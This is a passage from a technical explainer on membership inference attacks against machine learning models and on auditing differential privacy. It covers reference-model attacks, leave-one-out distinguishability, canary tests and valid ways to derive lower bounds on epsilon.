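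A shared threshold has to be about 7.05 to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, because too many sharp non-members would score above a lower one. It identifies 3% of the sharp members and practically none of the blurred ones, or 1.6% overall. Separate thresholds, each with a false positive rate of 1%, identify 1.7% of the sharp members and 75% of the blurred ones, or 38% overall. The models are the same in both cases, but the shared threshold misses the leakage because a blurred X-ray that the model has memorised still scores lower than a sharp one it has never seen.

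Real models show the same effect. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* examines the 1% of photographs on which a classifier had the lowest loss. An attack that uses the same loss threshold for every photograph would rank these as the most likely members, but only 48% of them were members, compared with half of all the photographs.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the records that only a per-record threshold finds are the exposed ones. They attacked 50 models trained on the same 5,000 shopping records, at a false positive rate of 30%. The per-record threshold caught about 450 records on at least 80% of the models, while shared thresholds missed those records on at least 80%. Only about 125 records showed the opposite pattern. The team then trained models with and without individual records from each group and found that the 450 were the most exposed. These records also tended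 to have higher losses than the ones that shared thresholds caught.

### What the cheaper attacks give up

Ye and colleagues' attacks all classify a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of non-member losses fall below it. The attacks differ in where those non-member losses come from.

| Attack | Losses used to set the threshold | Extra models | Members found at about 30% false positives |
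|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Other records, on other models | 999 | 57.6% |
| Population | Other records, on the target model | None | 59.2% |
| Reference | The same record, on models trained on other data | 999 | 73.0% |
| Distillation | The same record, on imitations of the target model | 999 | 78.0% |
| Leave-one-out | The same record, on models trained on the rest of the real dataset | A new group per record | 96.8% |

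The population attack takes almost no compute, but it doesn't adjust for how hard each record is to predict. The reference attack adjusts for this difficulty but not for the other records in the target model's training set, so its threshold reflects an average over many possible datasets.

The distillation attack tries to recover some of that missing information. It labels fresh records from the population with the target model's predictions and trains new models on them. These models pick up much of what the target learned from its data, but they have almost certainly never trained on the record in question. They only approximate the target, and at a false positive rate of 5% the distillation attack found 18.0% of members, slightly fewer than the reference attack's 20.4%. It also requires training a new set of models for every target.

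**LiRA**, the likelihood ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, comes closest to the direct procedure. The attacker trains reference models on random subsets of a large pool, so that about half of them include any given record. For each record, the attacker fits one normal curve to the scores of the models that trained on it and another to the scores of those that didn't, then calculates how much more likely the target model's score is under the first curve than under the second. This is the fixed-record game from the third section, so the attacker can use the same models for every record. However, LiRA can miss records that are exposed only in a particular dataset. On a classifier of small photographs, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

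An offline version of LiRA uses only models that didn't train on the record. It measures how many standard deviations the target model's score lies above their average score. The attacker can then test new records without training new models, but doesn't know what score to expect if the record had been included.

**RMIA**, from Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri's *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), is designed for attackers who can train only a few reference models. The attacker divides the probability that the target model gives to the record's correct label by the average probability from the reference models. For the blurred X-ray, with half the reference models trained on it, this might be 88% divided by 58%, or about 1.5. The attacker does the same for many other records from the population. An unrelated X-ray might get 90% from the target model and an average of 92%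 from the reference models, a ratio of 0.98. The membership score is the share of these other records whose ratio is lower than the blurred X-ray's by at least a chosen factor. If the factor is 1, requiring a score of at least 99% to call the record a member gives an expected false positive rate of about 1%.

With a single reference model, RMIA's AUC on a classifier of photographs was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. This makes sense because LiRA relies on how much a record's score normally varies, which can't be measured with one model. RMIA compares the record with other records instead. But it uses only the average for each record, so it can mistake large fluctuations in a score between training runs for a sign of membership. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA beats LiRA at any computing budget, but a later study of language models found LiRA more effective.

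Rita and colleagues use no reference models. They estimate how the target model would score the record without training on it by querying the model on similar records it hasn't seen. For a photograph of a dog, these could be other photographs of dogs or variations made with an image generator. A record that is too different is a poor substitute, but one that is too similar may get a high score because the model memorised the original. On three collections of photographs, this method came much closer to the performance of reference-model attacks than earlier methods that use a single trained model. The tests used mislabelled photographs to increase memorisation, so they are a favourable case for the method.

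A high LiRA score is weaker evidence that a particular record was in the training data than early results suggested. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested the attack on models trained with standard measures against overfitting, set the thresholds without using the target model's membership labels, and assumed that members were a minority of the candidates. Precision fell substantially from near-perfect levels. The ranking of records remained informative, but the top-ranked records changed between runs. LiRA is useful for screening, but an auditor shouldn't treat the records it flags in one run as a reliable list of members.

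### Calculating the difference without training the models

In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023), a team that includes two of the researchers behind the attacks in the table replaces retraining with a formula. They define leave-one-out distinguishability, or LOOD, as the statistical distance between the predictions of models trained with the record and those of models trained without it:

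LOOD(Q) = dist( predictions on Q without the record, predictions on Q with it ).

Q is the input or set of inputs on which the observer queries the model. The rest of the dataset stays fixed, and the randomness comes from training. The team mainly uses KL divergence as the distance.

To calculate the two distributions, they model the network as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel K(x, x′) describes how closely the predictions for two inputs move together. A very wide network with random starting weights behaves like such a process, and its architecture determines the kernel. Conditioning the process on a training set D with labels y gives a normal distribution for the prediction at Q, with

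mean m = K_QD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance v = K_QQ − K_QD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ K_DQ.

K_QD holds the kernel values between Q and the training records, K_DD holds those among the training records, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. Calculating m and v once without the record (m₀, v₀) and once with it (m₁, v₁) gives, for a single query,

LOOD = ½ [ v₀/v₁ − 1 − log(v₀/v₁) + (m₀ − m₁)²/v₁ ].

With K = 1 for a record with itself and σ² = 0.1, adding a record with label 1 that is unrelated to everything else in the dataset changes the prediction for it from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 0.91 and variance 0.09, so LOOD is 8.3. If the dataset already contains an identical record with the same label, adding the second copy changes the mean only from 0.91 to 0.95 and the variance from 0.09 to 0.05. LOOD falls to 0.15 because the model has already learned from the first copy almost everything it could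 learn from the second.

#### Which input reveals the most

The direct procedure is to query each model on the record itself. For Gaussian processes, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues prove that the record is a stationary point of LOOD, meaning that a tiny change to the query leaves LOOD unchanged to first order. The theorem requires that every training record's kernel value with itself is 1 and that the kernel's gradient is zero where its two inputs coincide. Common kernels meet these conditions, including those of wide networks if all inputs are scaled to the same length.

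When the record is unrelated to the rest of the dataset, LOOD depends only on the kernel value between the query and the record. If the two coincide, the kernel value is 1 and LOOD is 8.3. At a kernel value of 0.9, LOOD drops to 2.0. LOOD is flat at the record because the kernel is flat at its peak. When the dataset contains other related records, the proof splits the slope of LOOD into three parts. At the record, the part from the ratio of variances is zero and the two parts that involve the gap between the means cancel, so the slope is still zero.

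A stationary point isn't necessarily a maximum, so the team also tested whether querying the record itself reveals the most. They perturbed 70 photographs along random directions, and in the Gaussian-process model, querying the original photograph always revealed the most. For trained networks, the most revealing query was usually close to the original. Optimising up to eight queries together never did better than querying the record alone. The one practical exception occurs when the training software normalises the inputs using averages computed from the dataset. Removing one record then slightly changes all the others, and a modified query can reveal more than the record.

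The same result makes an attack possible. Searching from random pixels for the query that best separated the two distributions usually produced an image that closely resembled the missing photograph. An adversary would need the prediction distributions from models trained with and without the photograph, which is a strong assumption.

#### The effect of the activation function

Each unit in a neural network passes its input through an activation function. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner. GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues prove that LOOD must be small when the kernel is close to a constant. In such a network all inputs look nearly alike, so training on one of them leaves little trace specific to that input. At the same depth, ReLU networks have kernels closer to a constant than GeLU networks do,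 so theory predicts that GeLU networks leak more.

The calculated LOOD for 500 photographs agreed with this, and the gap grew with depth. Attacks on trained ten-layer networks gave the same result for 20 photographs. The calculated LOOD differed between the two functions by a factor of more than 1.1 in 95% of cases. The paper's sentence with this figure has ReLU leaking more, but this appears to be a slip, since GeLU leaks more in the theorem, the plots and the conclusion. Smooth activations also tend to make models more accurate, so choosing ReLU for privacy may reduce accuracy.

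#### How far to trust the calculation

In one comparison, measuring leakage and influence by training 4,500 small networks took 100 GPU hours, while calculating them with the formula took 40 GPU minutes. The calculated values correlated strongly with the success of attacks on the retrained networks.

Correlation is enough for ranking records or comparing architectures, but LOOD doesn't measure a real model's privacy loss. The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, and resembles a real one mainly early in training. Real networks go on to learn features that the fixed kernel can't represent, and usually reach a different accuracy. The experiments used small sets of photographs, often of just cars and planes. The formula also involves a matrix with a row for every training record, so large datasets require a lot of computation. A sensible use would be to calculate LOOD for all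 records in a small dataset and then retrain without the few that score highest.

### Memorisation, influence and unlearning

Researchers compare models trained with and without some data to study what models memorise, why they make particular predictions, and how to make them forget. These three lines of research differ mainly in what they record and how they measure the difference between the models.

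| Measure | What is recorded from each model | How the two groups are compared |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Whether it classifies the record correctly | Difference in averages |
| Influence | Its loss on a chosen test record | Difference in averages |
| Membership inference | Its score on the record | True and false positive rates |
| LOOD | Its predictions on chosen inputs | Usually KL divergence |

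The theorist Vitaly Feldman defined a record's memorisation in 2020 as the probability that a model classifies the record correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. If 95% of models classify the blurred X-ray correctly after training on it and 20% do otherwise, its memorisation is 0.75. In the game with a fixed record and dataset, memorisation is also the membership advantage of an adversary who says "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Any limit on the best adversary's advantage therefore limits memorisation too. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, for example, no record's memorisation can exceed 0.46.

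However, low memorisation doesn't guarantee a low privacy loss. If every model classifies a record correctly, the record's memorisation is zero, even if training on it raises the model's confidence from 90% to 99.9% and makes models trained with it easy to tell apart from those trained without it.

Influence measures how much removing a training record changes the loss on a test record, which helps explain where a prediction came from. The influence function is a common way to estimate this change without retraining, using the local slope and curvature of one trained model's loss. It works well for simple models but poorly for deep networks. In tests by Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, the difference in average predictions calculated from Gaussian processes matched the results of retraining better than the influence function did.

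Comparing averages can also miss a large difference in spread. If the unrelated record from the LOOD example had a label of 0, the average prediction of models trained without it, adding the record would leave the mean at 0 but cut the variance from 1 to 0.09. The difference in averages would be zero, while LOOD would be 3.8. An observer who saw a prediction of 1.5 could be almost certain that the model was trained without the record. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues found records that attacks could detect easily despite a small difference in averages, especially when the record was random noise.

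Unlearning means removing a record's effect from a trained model without retraining from scratch. The natural test compares many unlearned models with many models trained without the record. If no observer can tell the two groups apart, the unlearning worked. A high loss on the record isn't enough to show this. Models that never saw the blurred X-ray give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 27%, so if an unlearning method lowers this to 2%, an observer can infer that the X-ray was in the original training data.

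Publishing a model both before and after a record is added or removed creates a further risk, because the observer then has a model from each world. The clinic's Monday and Tuesday sums were an extreme case. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) analyse this risk in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* for averages that are updated as new data arrive. Suppose a hospital adds 100 patients each month and publishes the running average. A patient whose value is three standard deviations above the mean joins in month ten. An observer who sees only the month-ten average must detect one patient among 1,000, with an effective μ of about 0.09. An observer who also has the month-nine average can subtract nine times that average from ten times the new one to get the average for month ten's patients alone. This observer has to detect one patient among only 100, and the effective μ rises to about 0.3.

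Michel and colleagues prove that only the releases immediately before and after the record's arrival matter in this setting. Against models trained by gradient descent, an attack based on the same idea was also more successful than attacks on the final model alone. An auditor who receives successive versions of a model should therefore compare them, and a developer should count the whole series as a single release.

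### What strong attacks find in language models

Until 2025, most attacks on large language models did not use reference models, because training them takes so much compute, and many attacks performed little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the models leaked very little or the attacks were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion weights on public web text, and attacked them using LiRA, usually with 128 reference models. They chose LiRA because it worked better than RMIA in this setting.

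The attack clearly beat guessing, so the earlier failures were partly due to the attacks themselves. But its success was modest when the models were trained in the usual way, with one pass through a dataset of about 20 tokens per weight. The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, and using 256 reference models instead of 128 barely changed it. Larger models weren't consistently more exposed. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million weights, while the largest model scored 0.55. Larger models did leak more when Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, so much of the protection in normal training seems to come from the dataset growing with the model.

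Repetition had a larger effect. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass through its data, but 0.74 after two passes through half as much data. Another model reached 0.80 after ten passes. This matters for developers who adapt an existing model to a small private dataset, since they often make several passes.

The chance of correctly identifying a given training text varied with the random seed, with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. For many texts it was close to 50%, so the answer could flip from one run to the next. One model's result for a single text is therefore weak evidence, which matches the finding about LiRA's highest-ranked records in image classifiers. Longer texts and those seen late in training were easier to detect.

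Detecting a text was also much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 713 had been in its training data. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, an adversary would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those tokens.

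These results are the best available reference point for ordinary pretraining, but the AUC is an average, so some texts may be much more exposed than it suggests. The largest model was also far smaller than those in wide use in 2026. Newer work is trying to reduce the training these measurements require. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the gold standard for high-precision attacks, but proposes a method that trains no models at all. Such methods need checking against LiRA on models small enough to retrain, because a low score from an untested attack could mean either that the model is private or that the attack is weak.

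### What can be claimed when retraining is impossible

A newspaper that suspects a company of training on its articles can't retrain the company's model without them. It may be able to show that the model has a low loss on an article, but a court would want to know the false positive rate, which is the share of models trained without the article that would still have such a low loss. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that this rate can't be established by membership attacks on production models. Measuring it requires the company's dataset, its training procedure and enough money to train the model repeatedly.

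A common workaround is to test the attack on articles published after the model was trained. These are certainly non-members, but they describe later events and may differ in style, as the third section explained. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a perfectly matched comparison set would not give the false positive rate for the article in question. Suppose that half of all models trained without that article would have a loss of 0 on it and half a loss of 1, while every other unseen article always has a loss of 1. If we accuse the company of training on an article whenever the loss is below 0.5, we would never accuse it over a comparison article, but the false positive rate for the article in question would be 50%.

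Choosing articles from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the differences between the two sets. But the method then applies only to articles from that short period, and the company may have collected the newspaper's website long before the official cutoff.

Another proposal is to compare the published article with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that includes "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data includes reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about them. The comparison would show that the model has information about the books, which doesn't prove that it trained on them.

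Similar records cause a related problem in smaller datasets. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks that correctly identify a member often also flag non-members that closely resemble it. A company accused of using a patient's record could point to these errors and argue that it used a similar record instead. This finding also limits Rita and colleagues' neighbour method, which relies on similar records behaving like non-members.

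#### Getting the false positive rate from a random choice

A sound test is possible if the data owner prepares before publishing. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden in the page's code. A record inserted on purpose in this way, so that someone can later test for it, is called a canary. To test a model, the newspaper calculates the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives, then checks where the real one ranks. If the model never trained on the number, it has no reason to prefer that number to any other, so

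false positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible canaries)

for a test that accuses the company when the real canary ranks among the top k. With a billion possible numbers, a rank in the top ten million gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. Nobody has to retrain anything, because the probability comes from the newspaper's random choice and not from the training. The choice must be uniform, and the number must not affect anything else in the training data, so a hidden string that nobody quotes is much better than a memorable phrase.

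Gaucher and colleagues use the same idea in a theoretical analysis of published averages. The attacker knows the population's true mean and measures how strongly a record points in the same direction as the error in the published average. For a record drawn at random from the population and not used in the average, this score follows a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width the attacker can calculate exactly. The attacker therefore knows the false positive rate, however the curator produced the average. The calculation assumes normally distributed data with a known mean, and nobody has such a description of the world's news articles.

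Zhang and colleagues consider two other kinds of evidence sound. The owner can watermark the text before publishing it, using a secret key to favour certain words slightly. They can then test whether a model has picked up that preference. In research Zhang and colleagues cite, the preference was detectable with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The owner can also show that the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage in response to a short prompt, which is extremely unlikely if it never trained on the text. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that this test would miss most of the texts a model trained on.

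A successful canary test proves that the model trained on the canary, a random string, and by implication on the page that contained it. The test doesn't measure the privacy loss for the article on that page, because a model may memorise a random string more or less easily than ordinary prose. Without retraining or a random choice made in advance, an outsider can rank records by how likely they seem to have been in the training data, but can't give a trustworthy error rate for the claim that any one of them was.

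## Turning attack errors into a lower bound on ε

Unlike an outsider, someone who can run the training procedure can measure both of an attack's error rates. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do, so if an attack does better than ε = 2 allows, the procedure's true ε is above 2. An audit calculates a lower bound on ε, at a stated confidence, from the measured error rates. The true ε lies between this lower bound and the upper bound that the developer proves from the algorithm, provided the proof and the code are both correct.

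### The steps of an audit

The order of the steps matters for the statistics. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, describe a formally valid version, which comes down to this:

1. **Choose a dataset and a canary.** The two worlds are the dataset without the canary and the same dataset with it.
2. **Train models in both worlds,** using a fresh random seed each time.
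3. **Fix the attack and its threshold** without looking at the models that will count towards the result. The auditor can try out thresholds on other models and then discard those models.
4. **Count the errors,** meaning the false positives among the models trained without the canary and the misses among those trained with it.
5. **Calculate an upper limit for each error rate,** to allow for luck.
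6. **Invert the privacy inequality** to find the smallest ε that would permit error rates this low.

Since the guarantee covers every record, the auditor may choose a canary that is as easy to detect as possible. Auditors often use a mislabeled photograph or a blank image. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, who brought this kind of audit to machine learning in 2020, built a canary that points in the direction where the ordinary training data vary least, so that its effect stands out. They also inserted several copies of it. If one record can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, four copies can multiply it by at most e^(4ε), so the auditor divides the resulting bound by four.

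An auditor with more access can insert a gradient directly instead of a record. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses a "Dirac" gradient, which is zero for every weight except one, where it equals the clipping limit. Ordinary records barely affect that coordinate, so the inserted gradient's contribution is easy to see.

The result is a lower bound on the procedure's ε, whichever canary the auditor uses. An ordinary patient's privacy loss may be far lower, because the auditor chose the canary for being easy to detect.

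### An example with 1,000 models in each world

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models without a canary and 1,000 with it. The attack produces 10 false positives in the first group and 700 false negatives in the second. The auditor wants 95% confidence and uses δ = 10^-5.

The 10 false positives give an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate could be higher, since the auditor may have seen fewer false positives than expected by chance. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer false positives would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is calculated from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation.

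| | Errors counted | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.83% |
| Misses | 700 of 1,000 | 70.0% | 72.8% |

Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so both hold with a probability of at least 95%. The direct route puts them into the two inequalities from the second section, rearranged for ε:

ε ≥ ln[ (1 − δ − miss rate) / (false positive rate) ]

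ε ≥ ln[ (1 − δ − false positive rate) / (miss rate) ]

The first gives ln(0.272/0.0183), or about 2.7, and the second gives 0.3. Both rely on the same two limits, so the auditor can use the larger result without lowering the confidence level. The procedure's ε is therefore at least 2.7, with 95% confidence. If the developer had claimed an ε of 2, this would be strong evidence of a mistake. A claim of 8 would be consistent with the audit, though far above the lower bound.

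The observed rates alone would have given 3.4, so allowing for chance lowered the bound by 0.7. The reduction is much larger when the counts are small. Suppose the attack labels 11 of the 1,000 models trained with the canary as "member", and only one of the others. The ratio of 11 to 1 corresponds to an ε of about 2.4, but the confidence limits for the two rates overlap, so the audit gives no positive lower bound. Modi and colleagues show that such cases still occur with many more models, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of positives.

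Even with a perfect attack, the number of models limits the ε that an audit can certify. If the attack makes no errors on 1,000 models in each world, the upper limit for both error rates is 0.37%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error more than 97.5% of the time. By the direct route, the auditor can then certify an ε of only ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6, even if the true ε is infinite. With n models per world, the upper limit on the error rates is roughly 3.7/n, so the highest ε that an audit can certify is about ln(n/3.7). Training ten times as many models raises this maximum by only 2.3. Certifying an ε of 8 would take about 11,000 models in each world and no attack errors.

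### What the Gaussian conversion assumes

The auditor can get a much higher bound from the same counts by assuming that the procedure has a Gaussian trade-off curve. One point on such a curve determines μ:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate).

With the upper limits from the table, this is 2.09 − 0.61, or about 1.5. The formula from the second section converts this to an ε of about 7 at δ = 10^-5. The attack made the same errors as before, but the certified ε rises from 2.7 to about 7.

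The direct route gives a low figure because it uses only one pair of error rates and assumes nothing about the others. On a Gaussian curve with a μ of about 1.5, the test that reveals an ε of 7 has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100 million and detects about 4 in 100,000 members. An auditor with 1,000 models per world will almost certainly see no positives from this test. With the Gaussian formula, the auditor can estimate how often they occur from errors that are common enough to count, much as someone who knows that heights follow a normal distribution could estimate the share of very tall people from a modest sample.

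In the example, most of the gap between the two bounds comes from this difference and would remain with unlimited data. Nasr and colleagues describe a Gaussian procedure with an ε of 1. Their attack on it has a false positive rate of 23% and the lowest miss rate the procedure permits, yet the direct route gives an ε of only 0.3, however many models the auditor trains. For DP-SGD on a worst-case dataset, with an attacker who sees every step, they found that the direct route needed 100 million observations to get close to the proven ε, while the Gaussian conversion needed 1,000.

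The inference fails if the curve has another shape. Randomised response with an ε of 3.4 gives the true answer 96.8% of the time. An attacker who says "member" only after a randomly chosen 31% of the "yes" answers has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, as in the example. The direct bound of 2.7 is correct for this procedure, but the Gaussian bound of 7 is more than twice the true ε.

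Unlike randomised response, DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, but Modi and colleagues prove that two of its ordinary features can produce curves that aren't Gaussian. The first is Poisson sampling. When the clinic includes each patient by coin toss, as in the fourth section, the likelihood ratio never falls below 1/2. A Gaussian shift allows ratios arbitrarily close to zero, so no value of μ fits. An auditor who applied the formula anyway would get a μ of 0.44 from the test with a 50% false positive rate and 0.69 from the test with a 1% rate.

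The second feature is keeping the intermediate models secret. Suppose the clinic draws a random number, includes the target only if that number is positive, and publishes only the final noisy sum. An observer who sees only the sum faces the same mixture as in the coin-toss example. Seeing the random number too would remove the mixture, leaving two Gaussians to tell apart if the number is positive and no difference to detect otherwise. A common defence of the conversion is that many small private steps add up to something nearly Gaussian. Modi and colleagues point out that the theorem behind this defence assumes an observer who sees every step, so it doesn't automatically cover audits of the final model.

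The assumption that the trade-off curve is Gaussian is easiest to defend when an auditor checks the noise in individual steps. At every training step, Nasr and colleagues prepare two noisy gradients, one with the canary gradient and one without, and measure how strongly each points in the canary's direction. Each step therefore gives one observation with the canary and one without, so two training runs can provide thousands of observations. When looking for programming errors, they include the canary in every step so that sampling can't distort the curve. They then convert the bound for one step into a bound for the whole run. Where sampling matters, they use the trade-off curve that a privacy accountant computes for DP-SGD instead of the Gaussian one.

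An audit report should give both figures and state the assumption behind the larger one. In the example, 2.7 is a certified lower bound on ε, but 7 is one only if the trade-off curve is Gaussian.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

The example assumed that the auditor fixed the threshold in advance. Trying every threshold on the 2,000 scores and reporting the highest bound can produce a bound that is too high, even though DP limits every attack and a stronger attack gives a better bound. By chance, unusually few of the models trained without the canary may score above one of these thresholds. The Clopper–Pearson limit allows for luck at a single threshold, but an auditor who searches through hundreds is likely to pick one where the luck was exceptional.

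Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect in simulations with a known true answer. In each simulated audit, they drew scores from two normal distributions a distance μ apart, calculated the Gaussian lower bound at 95% confidence, and checked whether it exceeded μ. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting. A valid lower bound should exceed μ in at most 5% of them.

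| Scores per world (true μ = 2) | Best threshold on the same scores | Threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.4% | 0.2% |

The selection bias got worse with more data, probably because a larger set of scores offers more chances to find a threshold that looks good by chance. With a fixed threshold, the bounds almost never exceeded the true ε. The calculation includes a full safety margin for each of the two error rates, but both estimates are rarely far too low at once. With only 100 scores per world, the extra margin was enough to offset the selection bias.

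A bound that is too high matters most when someone uses the audit to check a privacy claim. With 10,000 scores per world and a near-perfect attack, an auditor who picks the best threshold could wrongly find a violation in about one out of five audits of a correct program. The problem went unnoticed for years because most attacks were weak, so even the inflated bounds stayed well below the proven ε.

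Of the six earlier audits that Dorseuil and colleagues examined, five chose the best threshold, or the best number of guesses, on the same scores they used to compute the bound. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is "technically not valid". They argue that the choice shouldn't matter because every threshold gives the same μ on a Gaussian curve. This is true of the exact error rates, but rates counted from a finite number of models contain random error, so the estimated μ varies with the threshold.

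When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated the bounds from these five audits with valid methods, the bounds fell by 5% to 93%. The largest drop was from 0.54 to 0.04, for a white-box audit of a model with a proven ε of 1. Bias in the original bounds explains only part of these drops, because the valid methods are more cautious than necessary. The original figures are useful estimates of how much the models leak, but they aren't lower bounds at the stated confidence.

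### Valid ways to choose a threshold

An auditor who doesn't know a good threshold in advance has several options. **Holdout** uses some of the models to pick the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound. **K-fold** splits the scores into K groups and uses each group in turn to pick a threshold for the others. The auditor divides the permitted 5% risk by K when calculating each bound, then reports the highest of the K bounds.

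For the **Bonferroni correction**, the auditor fixes m thresholds before seeing the scores. Each threshold gets 1/m of the permitted risk, so the auditor can choose any of them afterwards. The **DKW inequality**, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, covers all thresholds by adding the same margin to every observed error rate. With 1,000 models per world, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

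The table applies each method to the earlier example, assuming the observed error rates stay at 1% and 70% in every subset of the models.

| Method | Certified ε, direct route | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 2.7 | The choice may be poor |
| Holdout, half the models | 2.4 | Fewer models for the bound |
| K-fold, K = 5 | 2.4 | Stricter confidence limits |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 2.3 | Gets looser as the list grows |
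| DKW | 1.6 | Very loose when an error rate is near zero |

DKW does badly here because it raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5.3%. It works better with the Gaussian conversion, which can use a threshold in the middle. If the scores are Gaussian, a threshold where both error rates are about 18% would give a μ of 1.5 even after adding the DKW margin, matching the μ from the threshold fixed in advance.

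Dorseuil and colleagues compared the methods on real audits and found that none was best in all of them. DKW and K-fold gave the highest valid bounds when the auditor had trained many models. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold as a default. It was the only method that came first or second in every experiment, and it improved on the holdout in Jagielski and colleagues' audit by up to 40%. The auditor also has to choose the method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds reintroduces selection bias.

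Keeping the bound valid can make it much looser when there are few models. In Modi and colleagues' experiments, the Bonferroni correction often reduced the bound to almost zero, and holdout bounds were often three to ten times looser than the uncorrected ones. They also tuned the training settings on separate models that they then discarded, because searching for settings that make an audit look good is another form of selection.

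### Auditing with a single training run

Training 2,000 models is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many observations from one model by testing many canaries at once:

1. Prepare a large set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Add the canary to the training data if the coin lands heads.
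2. Train one model.
3. Give each canary a score, with higher scores for those that the model seems to have trained on.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

All the scores come from the same model, so they may not be independent, and the Clopper–Pearson limits for separate models don't apply. But a fair coin flip decides whether each canary is included, so when δ = 0, the accuracy cap from the second section still applies. Each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if the observer knows how all the other coins landed. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is therefore no higher than if each guess were independently right with that maximum probability.

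Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 95 are right. If a coin landed heads 95 times in 100 flips, we could say with 95% confidence that its probability of heads is at least 89.8%, which requires an ε of at least ln(0.898/0.102), or about 2.2. If all 100 guesses were right, the bound would be about 3.5. When δ is positive, the calculation includes a correction that depends on the number of canaries.

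Abstaining helps because the auditor can limit the guesses to canaries with extreme scores. But the auditor has to choose how many guesses to make. The original auditors tried several numbers and reported the best bound, which creates the same selection bias as searching for a threshold. Holdout, K-fold and Bonferroni still work with the number of guesses in place of the threshold, but DKW doesn't, because it requires independent scores.

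#### Comparing the guesses with a trade-off curve

For DP-SGD, the method gives a lower bound much smaller than ε even when the attacker guesses as well as possible. An ε of 8 permits almost 3,000 correct guesses for each wrong one, but Gaussian noise rarely allows an attacker to be that certain.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri address this in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (2025). They keep the coin flips and the guesses, but calculate how many correct guesses a whole trade-off curve would permit. In their experiments, they test the observed number against the curves of Gaussian procedures with different amounts of noise, rule out those too private to explain it, and convert the result to ε. These bounds are higher but rest on the same kind of assumption as the Gaussian conversion for separate models.

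*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor divides the canaries into small sets, trains on one from each set, and guesses which one was used. The paper itself tries to improve the attack's guesses when the auditor can only insert training records and observe the finished model.

#### Interference between canaries

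A one-run audit of this kind cannot detect some privacy losses, however good the attack is. Suppose an auditor tests the clinic's noisy sum with 100 canaries, each with a value of 1 and each included by coin flip. To tell whether one canary is in the sum, the auditor must distinguish a shift of 1 from the random variation caused by the other 99 canaries, which has a variance of 24.75. The clinic's own noise raises the total variance to 25.75, so the effective μ is only 0.2, and a guess about any one canary is right about 54% of the time, compared with the 69% that the true μ of 1 allows. As in the third section, removing the clinic's noise would hardly improve the guesses, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other records.

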